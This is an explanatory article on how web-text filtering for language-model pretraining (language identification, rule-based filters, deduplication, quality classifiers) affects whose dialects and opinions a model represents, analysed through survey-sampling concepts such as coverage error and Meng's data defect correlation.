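# How pretraining data quality filters shape whose perspectives a language model represents

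## How web text is filtered into training data

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues. The text it learns from is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant by training it on instructions, preferences and rewards, but uses far less text.

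Developers discard most web text before training, partly to remove spam, menus and duplicates, and partly to keep the text they expect to make a better model. A quality filter is any automatic rule or model that decides which documents to keep based on their supposed quality. People who speak different dialects, live in different regions and hold different opinions do not all write the same kinds of pages, so a filter may keep more text from some groups than from others.

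### From page to corpus

A hypothetical example is a blog where a Texas family posts in a mix of English and Spanish. It has recipes, a grandmother's memories, captioned photographs, and comments from cousins.

A page must be in a crawl before it can enter a corpus. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered snapshots of the web since 2007, though some companies also run their own crawlers. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), which describes an early pipeline from Facebook, puts one snapshot at about 3 billion pages. A snapshot is only a sample of the web, so the crawler may never have fetched a given page.

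Next, a program strips out the page's code and keeps its text. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found too many menus and stock phrases in them. A model trained on text freshly extracted from the raw pages scored higher, and the team built FineWeb, its 15-trillion-token corpus, that way. Extraction tools differ in what they treat as clutter. In *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), switching from one common tool to another yielded 28.6 percent more tokens that a quality classifier rated highly. On the family blog, the captions and comments are probably most at risk at this step.

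Language identification is the filtering step most likely to remove a bilingual page. The usual tool, a small classifier called fastText, gives a page a score between 0 and 1 for each of 176 languages. Suppose a blog in English and Spanish scores 0.55 for English and 0.40 for Spanish. It would pass the English threshold of 0.3 in Nemotron-CC and that of 0.5 in *CuraWeb* (2026), a recent open corpus, but not FineWeb's threshold of 0.65. If neither language reached 0.5, the pipeline of Wenzek and colleagues would discard the blog as having no clear language. That pipeline collects text in 174 languages and would have kept the same blog if it were entirely in Spanish.

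Rule-based filters then count surface features. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of one web snapshot and set thresholds where the worse version was over-represented. They tested the 16 resulting rules by training small models and kept three. These remove a document if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22 percent of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent. Recipes, poems and remembered conversations are mostly short lines without full stops, so the rules could remove them regardless of their content. Su and colleagues found that a conventional set of such rules also removed 18.1 percent of the tokens that a quality classifier had rated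 highly.

Blocklists are even cruder. The pipeline for C4, a corpus built from a 2019 crawl, drops any page that contains a single word from a list of "bad words", even if the word appears only in a joke in the comments. Many pipelines also drop whole sites that appear on lists of spam and adult addresses. In *CuraWeb*, this step removed 5.5 percent of the documents that reached it.

Removing duplicates takes out far more, because the same page recurs in many snapshots and other sites copy it. For exact copies a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one text per fingerprint. For near-copies, Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash:

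1. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words.
2. It computes 112 numbers from that set of runs and arranges them in 14 groups of 8.
3. It treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group.

If two documents have similarity *s* (the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined), any one number matches with probability *s*. The program detects the pair with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77 percent at *s* = 0.75. It keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates. The pipeline for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), keeps the most recently crawled one. If a recipe site has copied the grandmother's post, either rule can keep the copy and drop the original.

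Rule-based filtering, language filtering and deduplication remove most documents before any model scores their quality. Dolma 3 began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules and the English filter reduced that to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced it to 9.7 billion, under 4 percent of the original number.

### Model-based quality filters

A model then scores the remaining documents. Developers build such models in three main ways, which differ in where the standard of quality comes from.

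OpenAI's GPT-3 made the reference classifier well known. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl from a reference corpus that stood for high-quality text. The reference corpus combined Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier gave each crawled document a score *s* between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to this corpus. The developers then selected documents at random, favoring higher scores, rather than using a fixed cutoff. They kept a document if a draw from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 exceeded 1 − *s*, which happens with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. This probability is 42 percent at a score of 0.9, under 3 percent at 0.5 and 0.2 percent at 0. The whole process reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus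 that borrowed the method, reports that a parameter of 9 would have kept about 6 percent of its own crawl data. Its developers chose 3, which kept 24 percent and gave them the amount of text they needed.

Wenzek and colleagues used perplexity instead. For each of 48 languages, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each crawled page. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*-th token. Text that reads like Wikipedia has low perplexity. They split each language into equal thirds called head, middle and tail. Word representations trained on the English head scored 77.9 on analogy tests, against 62.0 for the tail. But the tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, including "blog comments with spoken-like text", so they labelled the thirds without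 deleting any, though other developers do use perplexity to delete text. Pages that mix languages also score worse, because a page labelled English goes to the English model, which gives Spanish sentences low probability.

To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A page earns one point for some basic information relevant to education and a second for addressing educational matters, even loosely or in a disorganised way. The third point requires coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fourth is for pages that resemble a textbook chapter, and the fifth is for pages suited to teaching up to grade-school level. Rating all of FineWeb with Llama 3 70B would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small regression model to imitate its ratings,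 applied it to the whole dataset, rounded the scores and kept pages with 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A grandmother's memories might earn a point or two, but would need to somewhat resemble a school lesson to earn the third.

At this cut, the small model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly accepted pages) of 82 percent on the 50,000 rated pages held back for testing. The score measures agreement with Llama 3, whose ratings the developers treated as correct, rather than agreement with teachers.

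Reference classifiers have since come back into use, with different positive examples. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a test bed that keeps the pool of web text and the training recipe fixed and changes only which documents are selected. For one comparison, they trained fastText classifiers that differed only in their positive examples, kept the top 10 percent of documents under each, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. One new set of positive examples combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, with high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

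| Positive examples | CORE score | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mix modelled on GPT-3's reference corpus | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 | 25.0 |

CORE averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. MMLU is an exam with four options per question, so guessing yields 25 percent and the differences in that column are weak evidence. The instruction-like examples did clearly better on CORE. Li and colleagues' filter therefore favours pages that sound like a helpful answer to a question, which a family writing for its relatives has no particular reason to produce. They also found that human judgements of quality had limited value for identifying useful training text.

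### What a quality score measures

The dependence on the reference corpus follows from what a classifier estimates. Suppose that developers train it on equal numbers of reference documents and web documents. Let *p*ref(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* under the reference corpus and *p*web(*x*) its probability under the web. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier gives *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) / (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*)),

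and a rearrangement gives

*s*(*x*) / (1 − *s*(*x*)) = *p*ref(*x*) / *p*web(*x*).

A score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely under the reference corpus as under the web. Training classes of unequal size multiply this ratio by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of documents. A real classifier only approximates the formula, and the formula has no term for truth, clarity or usefulness. These qualities raise a document's score only to the extent that they are more common in the reference corpus than on the web. Everything else that distinguishes the corpus, such as its topics, register and dialect, also affects the score.

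In a hypothetical example, family blogs make up 2 percent of web text and 0.2 percent of the reference corpus, while encyclopedic prose makes up 1 percent of web text and 20 percent of the reference corpus. If the classifier distinguishes texts only by type, blogs have a reference-to-web ratio of 0.1 and a score of about 0.09, and encyclopedic prose has a ratio of 20 and a score of about 0.95. GPT-3's rule would keep 0.3 percent of the blogs and 66 percent of the encyclopedic prose. The ratio of blog text to encyclopedic prose would fall from 2:1 to less than 1:100.

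Selection moves the training distribution towards the reference corpus, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that this movement has a limit. A document can score highly because it is common in the reference corpus or because it is rare on the web. Keeping each document with a probability proportional to the ratio of its frequency in the reference corpus to its frequency on the web would, in theory, reproduce the reference distribution. Keeping only the top scorers instead favours the part of the reference corpus that least resembles ordinary web text.

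The researchers tested this with models of 350 million parameters, trained on increasingly strict selections from a large web corpus. Accuracy on a science quiz generally rose as the selection tightened. The models first got better and then worse at predicting the reference corpus, except when that corpus was the quiz's own questions. For two of the reference corpora, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. When they sorted one reference corpus into tenths by score, prediction kept improving on the highest-scoring tenths but got much worse on the lowest-scoring ones.

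A Wikipedia-trained classifier favors text that resembles Wikipedia, but also text that is unlike the web in general. Everyday writing can therefore score low simply because it is so common on the web.

Not every filter estimates a ratio of probabilities. Perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia uses only the numerator, which is the text's probability under that model, adjusted for length. An educational rating depends on the written prompt and the rating model's tendencies instead of a reference corpus.

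### Why developers filter, and current recipes

Developers filter web text because it yields higher benchmark scores for the same amount of computation. The 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on their filtered corpus scored 64 percent on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much computation. A small model trained on about 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu reached an MMLU score that required 300 billion tokens of another open corpus. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) accordingly defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for pretraining, and explicitly not as a property of the document. That prediction is a proxy for benchmark performance. Filtering removes most of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which questions whether models need such strict filtering, reports that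 the full DCLM pipeline keeps 2.1 percent of the original pool.

Quality filtering has moved from rules towards learned classifiers, and from a single cutoff towards grades. The first *Dolma* corpus (2024) relied on rules and avoided model-based quality filters. Dolma 3 uses a DCLM-style classifier, with conversations between users and chatbots added to the positive examples. A second classifier sorts documents into 24 topics, and each topic is divided into 20 quality grades that determine how often a document appears in training. One illustrative schedule in *Olmo 3* drops the bottom 40 percent of a topic by quality and includes the top 5 percent seven times.

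Developers decide separately how much of each topic to include. The developers of Olmo 3 trained many very small models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of benchmark tasks, and chose that one. This mixture greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software, which leaves less room for subjects such as family life. In the final mix, 76 percent of tokens came from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs, 7 percent from code and 0.04 percent from Wikipedia. In this dataset, called Dolma 3, the examples used to train the filter matter far more than anything the developers add by hand. GPT-3's developers had used their reference corpora both to train the filter and as training data. Wikipedia made up 0.6 percent of the tokens available to them but 3 percent of the training mix.

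Nvidia's Nemotron-CC keeps more web text than FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Su and colleagues objected that those datasets discard about 90 percent of the data, which leaves too little for models that train on 15 trillion tokens. They score each document with three classifiers, two for educational value and the one from DCLM, and use the highest score, so a document needs to do well on only one. They then continued training a partly trained model on text from each of 20 score bands and used the benchmark results to group the bands into five quality levels. High-scoring text skips the rule-based filters, so a highly rated recipe would not be removed for missing full stops. They had a language model rewrite text at the lowest level in the style of Wikipedia, which might preserve the facts in a family's story but would be unlikely to preserve its dialect and voice.

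Developers use quality labels differently. The training recipe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeats Nemotron-CC's high-quality text three times and leaves out its medium-quality text, which at 2 trillion tokens is the largest of the five levels. For Nvidia's own *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49 percent of the first training phase, which was designed for diversity, and 38 percent of the second, which was designed for quality. Classifiers can also score text too highly. While training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia found that its classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative pages translated into English, including advertisements and everyday conversations.

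Most of these tools were first built for English. According to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), one project has trained separate classifiers for 20 languages, and a later one covers more than 100 with a single model. In principle, Spanish text can therefore be scored by its own standard, but a page that mixes two languages still has to pass language identification.

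These details all come from developers who publish their filtering methods. Closed laboratories disclose little about their filters, and Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets. *Institutional Books* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GLM and Kimi among the open-weight models whose developers also reveal little about their training data. Outsiders can test the published filters directly, but for most widely used models they have to use the model's behavior to infer how its training data was filtered.

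## Training data seen as a sample: coverage error and selection bias

A filtered corpus is a small part of all the text that people have written, and the text left out may differ from the text kept. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they question a few thousand people to learn about a whole country. They have named the ways a sample can go wrong and have formulas for the size of some of the errors. Much of this applies to training data, although a corpus differs from a poll in ways that limit the comparison.

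### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

Before the 1936 US presidential election, the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million ballot cards to people whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. Nearly 2.4 million people returned them. The magazine predicted that the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, would win 54 percent of the vote and President Franklin Roosevelt 41 percent. Roosevelt won with 61 percent.

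Statisticians sort such errors by the stage at which they arise, in a scheme called total survey error. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts this scheme to data from online platforms. The target population is everyone the survey should describe, here the 45.6 million people who voted. The sampling frame is the list from which the surveyor draws names. Coverage error arises when the list leaves out part of the target population or includes people outside it. Sampling error arises because the surveyor contacts only some of the people on the list. Part of it is random and shrinks as the sample grows, but part can be systematic if some people are less likely to be selected. Nonresponse error arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Measurement error is the gap between a recorded answer and the truth. Adjustment error can arise at the end, when the surveyor counts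 some answers more than others to correct earlier errors.

Nonresponse accounted for more of the Digest's error than coverage did, according to Lusinchi (2012) in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*. Textbooks usually blame coverage, because people with telephones and cars in the Depression were richer than the average voter. Lusinchi tested this explanation with a Gallup poll from May 1937, in which 764 people said they had received a Digest card. Roosevelt won 62.5 percent of the two-party vote, but his share was an estimated 56.6 percent among everyone on the mailing list and 42.9 percent on the returned cards. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

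This split is uncertain. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing a random sample, and 64 percent of the recipients in the poll said they had returned their cards, when the true figure was 24 percent. Lusinchi corrected for this but had no independent record of how the nonrespondents voted. Using the same poll, the political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. According to both analyses, the magazine would have picked the right winner if everyone had replied.

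The poll's size did not make it accurate. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* (Chance, Kerr and Palmer) reports that the Digest overstated the Republican share in every state in both 1928 and 1936, and that its editors answered criticism by pointing to the number of cards they had collected.

### The same errors in a corpus

Each stage of the poll has a rough counterpart in the making of a corpus.

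| Stage | Literary Digest | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Voters in 1936 | People, speakers, texts or users, depending on the question |
| Sampling frame | The mailing list | Web pages that a crawler can reach |
| Sampling | Almost none, since the cards went to the whole list | A crawl fetches only some of the pages |
| Nonresponse | Three in four recipients sent nothing back | Site owners block crawlers |
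| Measurement | Whether a card matched the sender's vote | Whether the extracted text shows what its author thinks |
| Adjustment | None | Developers repeat some texts and drop others |

The crawlable web, which serves as the sampling frame, leaves out private messages, most speech and pages behind a login. It also leaves out people who publish nothing, unless someone else puts their words online. Blocking a crawler resembles survey nonresponse because the page exists and the crawler requests it, but the site owner refuses access. Blocking distorts the corpus only to the extent that blocked sites differ from open ones. Unlike a survey respondent, a forum owner may decide for thousands of authors at once.

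Developers also adjust their data for a different purpose than pollsters do. A pollster with too few young respondents gives each one more weight, so that the sample matches the known share of young people in the population. Developers who repeat highly graded pages are trying to improve benchmark scores, and the repetition may make the corpus less representative of any population.

Quality filters select text by its content, which has no close counterpart in a normal survey. The Digest would have had to read the returned cards and throw away those with spelling mistakes. Such selection can bias a corpus even if the filter ignores opinions. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), a paper on what survey methods could offer AI developers, explains selection bias as a correlation between people's propensity to take part and whatever the survey measures. A surveyor who hands out questionnaires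 about health insurance in doctors' waiting rooms will overestimate the share of people who are insured. Similarly, if people who left school early are more likely both to hold a certain view and to write in short lines without full stops, a filter that removes such lines will also remove some of the support for that view.

### How large the error can be

The simplest formula for the error compares the covered part of a population with the rest. Let *u* be the share of the population that the frame leaves out, *C* the average among those it covers, and *U* the average among those it leaves out. The average of the whole population is

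*M* = (1 − *u*)*C* + *uU*,

and subtracting this from *C* gives the coverage bias:

*C* − *M* = *u*(*C* − *U*).

Suppose 30 percent of adults publish nothing online, and a policy has the support of 60 percent of those who publish and 40 percent of those who don't. The online average is then 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points higher than support among all adults. Collecting more pages from the same writers doesn't reduce this error, because it depends only on the share of adults who don't publish and the difference in support between the two groups. A sampling frame can leave out most of the population without causing this error if the people outside it hold the same views as those inside.

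The algebra applies to any division into included and excluded groups, so it also covers nonresponse. 76.2 percent of the people on the Digest's list did not reply. Lusinchi estimates that Roosevelt had the support of 42.9 percent of those who replied and 60.9 percent of those who did not. These estimates give a nonresponse error of 0.762 × (42.9 − 60.9) = −13.7 percentage points.

A researcher rarely knows the average among the excluded. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed the same error through a correlation instead. Take a population of *N* texts, of which *n* are in the corpus, and let *f* = *n*/*N*. For each text, let *R* be 1 if the text is in the corpus and 0 if it isn't, and let *G* be 1 if the text expresses a certain opinion and 0 if it doesn't. Then

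corpus average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between *R* and *G* over the whole population and *σ* is the standard deviation of *G*. Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation.

The derivation is short:

1. The corpus average equals the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, so the error equals the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*.
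2. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.
3. Because *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing this by *f* leaves √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

The identity is exact and assumes nothing about how the selection happened, as long as the recorded opinions are correct.

Suppose that a pipeline keeps a tenth of all texts, that half of the population's texts express the opinion (so *σ* = 0.5), and that the correlation is 0.05. The square root is 3, and the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075. The opinion appears in 57.5 percent of the corpus instead of 50 percent. Even this small correlation means that the pipeline keeps 11.5 percent of the texts with the opinion and 8.5 percent of the others.

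Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For a large population it is approximately

(*f*/(1 − *f*)) / *ρ*²,

which in this example is 44. The number of texts again plays no part. A tenth of 10 billion texts is worth no more, for estimating this average, than a tenth of 10 million. Pollsters commonly use a different effective sample size, which, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, reflects the cost of unequal weights but leaves out selection bias.

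The ordinary margin of error for a billion texts would be about 0.003 points, over two thousand times smaller than the actual error of 7.5 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In a large survey from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in the survey. At that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. Lusinchi's figures for the Digest poll imply a much stronger correlation, about −0.1, between voting for Roosevelt and returning a card, and an effective sample of only about six voters. The problem has continued since the days of postal polls, and *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same analysis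 to a poll on the 2024 presidential election.

Random selection avoids the paradox because it keeps the correlation near 1/√*N*, which is 0.00001 for 10 billion texts. A procedure that selects by content is very unlikely to produce a correlation that small by chance.

The correlation is also hard to measure because every text in the corpus has *R* = 1, so the corpus alone contains no direct evidence about it. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they learn the true result. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly solves the identity for the correlation in vaccination surveys. Unlike pollsters, developers can save the documents that a filter rejects and compare them with those it keeps. This shows the error from filtering, but not the error from pages that the crawler never fetched.

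Meng uses "quality" in a sharply different sense from machine learning. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), which studies how data quality affects pretraining, includes a simple model in which poor quality is noise added to each data point, so quality is highest with no noise. For Meng, quality depends on the purpose. Flawless texts by members of a single profession would be a perfect dataset under the noise definition, but very poor data for estimating what a country thinks.

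### Two filters in a row

For a filter, the ratio of retention rates, or relative retention, is often easier to interpret than the correlation, because the composition of the corpus depends only on that ratio. A stricter pipeline might keep 1.15 percent of texts that express a given opinion and 0.85 percent of the others. The opinion would still make up 57.5 percent of the corpus, but the correlation would fall from 0.05 to about 0.015.

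Small disadvantages in relative retention accumulate across filters. Suppose a group writes 10 percent of the texts, and each of two filters keeps the group's texts at half the rate of other texts. The odds that a text comes from the group start at 1 to 9. The first filter halves them to 1 to 18, which reduces the group's share to 5.3 percent. The second halves them again to 1 to 36, or 2.7 percent. In general, the final odds are the original odds multiplied by the relative retention at each step, whether the filters keep half of all documents or one in a hundred.

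This calculation assumes that the second filter is just as harsh on the texts that survive the first, which may be wrong. If both filters respond to the same nonstandard spellings, the first removes most texts that contain them, and the second may then keep the group's remaining texts at the normal rate. The group's share would stay at 5.3 percent, but the surviving texts would be those least like its usual writing. Filters that respond to different features, such as spelling and line length, are more likely to compound the loss. Researchers therefore have to run the filters in order rather than multiply retention rates measured separately on unfiltered text.

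### Which population a corpus should represent

All these errors are differences between the training data and a target population, which could be defined in at least four ways. A population of people would count everyone equally, including those who have never posted anything. A population of texts would count each text once, so someone who has left a thousand comments would count a thousand times and someone who has posted nothing would be left out. A population of speakers would weight each language or dialect by how many people speak it, however little they write. A population of users would consist of the people who ask the model questions.

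The choice of population to compare a corpus with can determine whether a language looks overrepresented or underrepresented. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compares 600 conversations from a public collection of chatbot prompts with estimates of the languages that internet users speak. English made up 76.3 percent of the conversations, but only an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users speak it. For Chinese, the figures were 1.8 and 19.4 percent. A corpus that was half English would have far too much English to represent the world's internet users and too little to represent the people in that collection. Those people were mostly early adopters on one platform, so they may not resemble today's chatbot users. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which discusses how to assemble prompt collections, warns that even prompts from real people can come from quite different populations.

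Taking current users as the target could also preserve the gaps in the corpus that kept other people away, since people whom a model serves badly have less reason to use it. If the target is texts, researchers can measure a filter's effect exactly by comparing its input with its output, but that measurement leaves out inequality in who writes online. People are the more natural target for questions about whose opinions a model expresses, and the error then includes everything from internet access to the final filter.

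Eckman and colleagues note in a footnote that they leave open whether "population" means the people who use a model or the people it affects. Eckman's slides from a later talk (2025) still list the choice of population as a research question.

Reweighting cannot fix some gaps, even when the target is clear. The paper *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which documents a Meta software package for correcting biased samples, gives the example of a survey about North America that includes only people in the United States. No weighting of the answers is likely to make them represent Canada. Correction is also easier when researchers know who is in the sampling frame. *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of Facebook users that could be corrected for nonresponse and coverage separately, because Facebook held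 information on users who did not answer, whereas the web has no such register of authors.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Survey researchers ask everyone the same question, but people write online for their own reasons, and most pages express no opinion on any given question. Some texts quote an opinion in order to attack it. Sen and colleagues add that an account may belong to an organization or a program, and that a researcher can't treat a thousand posts as the independent views of a thousand people. *G* in Meng's identity is therefore often uncertain or undefined for training data. The identity is more reliable for features such as dialect or place of origin, if researchers can identify them.

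A language model also does more than average its data. As Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, explain, a prompt can steer it towards a particular group's way of speaking. An idealized case shows why this matters. Suppose that all texts come from group A or group B. For a prompt *x*, a perfect model of the corpus would give a continuation *y* the probability

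*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(A|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, A) + *p*(B|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, B).

Let B be the group that two filters reduced from 10 to 2.7 percent of the corpus, and let A be the group that wrote the rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt comes from B's texts rather than A's are the odds in the corpus multiplied by how many times more likely the prompt is in B's texts than in A's. If the prompt is equally likely in both, B's texts supply 2.7 percent of the prediction, down from 10 percent before filtering. If the prompt contains wording that is 100 times as common in B's texts, they supply 74 percent, down from 92 percent. Filtering would thus matter most when a user asks a question in neutral wording, and less when the wording is typical of B. But if the filters had removed every text by B, the group's share would be zero for any prompt.

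The absolute amount of text also matters, though Meng's formula for the effective sample size doesn't depend on it. A group with 2.7 percent of a trillion-token corpus still has 27 billion tokens, which may be plenty for learning its vocabulary and grammar. However, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, reports that models perform worse on English dialects that are scarce on the open web, and that balanced data in later training reduces the gap without closing it. *Representative Language Generation* (2025), a theoretical paper, warns that diverse training data doesn't guarantee diverse output. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on language models as tools for social research, applies the term "coverage bias" to their training data and argues that the models simulate the views of rural people and linguistic minorities less accurately.

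Data that produces a large error in an average can still be useful for other purposes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), written by researchers behind a very large US survey on COVID-19, makes this point in response to critics who had used Meng's correlation to question the survey. The paper accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination rates, but says it was designed to detect local trends quickly, which the correlation can't assess. Similarly, a web corpus may represent public opinion poorly and still teach a model grammar, chemistry or programming.

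### Survey methods and labeled data

Survey methods suit the labels that paid workers attach to AI training data much better than they suit web text, because a labeler is a person answering a question, such as whether a post is offensive or which of two answers is better. Eckman and colleagues, whose position paper concerns this kind of data, note that the aim of labeling is to learn patterns that apply to new examples, not to estimate what share of the population finds a post offensive. Selection bias is still a risk, because the traits that lead people to take labeling work can also affect their judgments. For example, someone who cycles to work and resents cars in the bike lane might be more eager to label photographs of parking violations and quicker to see a violation.

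In a follow-up, *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which half the people readily see offensive language and half do not. Starting from real judgments of 3,000 tweets, they generated one balanced set of labels and two in which the less sensitive half supplied two-thirds or three-quarters of the labels. They trained a small classifier on each set. With skewed labels, the classifier's F1 score hardly changed, but its probabilities were further from the share of people who had called a tweet offensive, and the gap grew with the disagreement between the two halves. Duplicating the labels of the under-represented half corrected the probabilities. Duplication did not improve results for hate speech, which was rare in the data, except for some signs of benefit on ambiguous tweets.

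The unchanged F1 score is the result most relevant to pretraining. Developers choose their filters largely by benchmark accuracy, and this simulation suggests that benchmark accuracy can fail to reveal a skew in whose judgments a model has learned. The evidence is indirect because the experiment used a small classifier and invented groups, and it studied labels rather than web text. The correction also requires knowing each labeler's group and that group's share of the population, and a web page seldom identifies its author's group.

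## Who writes the sources that training data draws on

The Wikipedia articles, books, news stories and Reddit-linked pages in training data and reference corpora rarely come with much information about their authors, but research on editors, newsrooms and Reddit users gives a rough idea of who writes or selects them. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, whose selection of pages depends on the links between websites and on whether site owners allow its crawler.

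### Wikipedia, books, news and Reddit

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a small number of people write most of it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found a persistent shortage of women among Wikipedia's editors. Editors are also less likely to come from rural areas, and those areas get less coverage. The English edition covers the whole world, but mostly from an Anglo-American perspective. Of the ten people it mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

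The books in early corpora came from whatever large collections developers could get. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was trained partly on 7,185 self-published novels. The Pile used a collection called Books3, which seems to come from a torrent file of copyrighted e-books. In a preliminary look at Books3, Gururangan and colleagues found that American and British writers were the most common, especially authors of romances, mysteries and children's books. Publishers had already chosen which of these writers to print. Black people made up only 5 percent of the American publishing industry in 2020, although this is not the share of authors who are Black.

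Journalists are also unrepresentative of the population. Racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population in 2018, but 17 percent of newsroom staff and 13 percent of newsroom leaders. The median salary for American reporters and news analysts was $35,950 in 2020, which may keep out people without other financial support. House style guides also push articles towards one formal standard, so even a newsroom that matched the population would print little dialect.

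Reddit users affect training data more by choosing pages than by writing them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit users were male and 59 percent were between 18 and 29 years old; 43 percent identified as liberal and 19 percent as conservative. These figures are relevant to GPT-2's training data even if Reddit's users are quite different now, because people who joined after the pages were collected had no part in choosing them.

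OpenAI didn't release WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, an open copy from 2019. One percent of its 311,000 domains supply 75 percent of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* lead with 1.5 percent of documents each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. Of the ten largest sources, only the Canadian broadcaster CBC is from outside Britain and the United States. The corpus thus reflects both the young men who dominated Reddit and the professional journalists whose articles they mostly picked.

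### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. Outsiders can't check this for closed models. The best outside account of how the archive works is *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on 2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. Both rejected the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet. At the time, Common Crawl's database listed 25 billion web addresses. Its November 2026 release contains 2.2 billion pages.

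Since 2017 the crawler has relied mainly on a measure called harmonic centrality to decide which addresses to fetch. The measure scores a domain by how easily a reader could reach it from other domains by following links. For a domain *v*,

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*, *v*),

where the sum runs over all other domains *u*, and *d*(*u*, *v*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *u* to *v*. A domain that links directly to *v* adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to *v* adds nothing.

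Suppose ten family blogs link to a village newspaper and nobody links to the blogs. The newspaper scores 10. If its only link came instead from a national newspaper that 10,000 other domains link to, it would score 1 + 10,000 × ½ = 5,001. So one link from a well-connected site can raise a site's score far more than many links from a small community.

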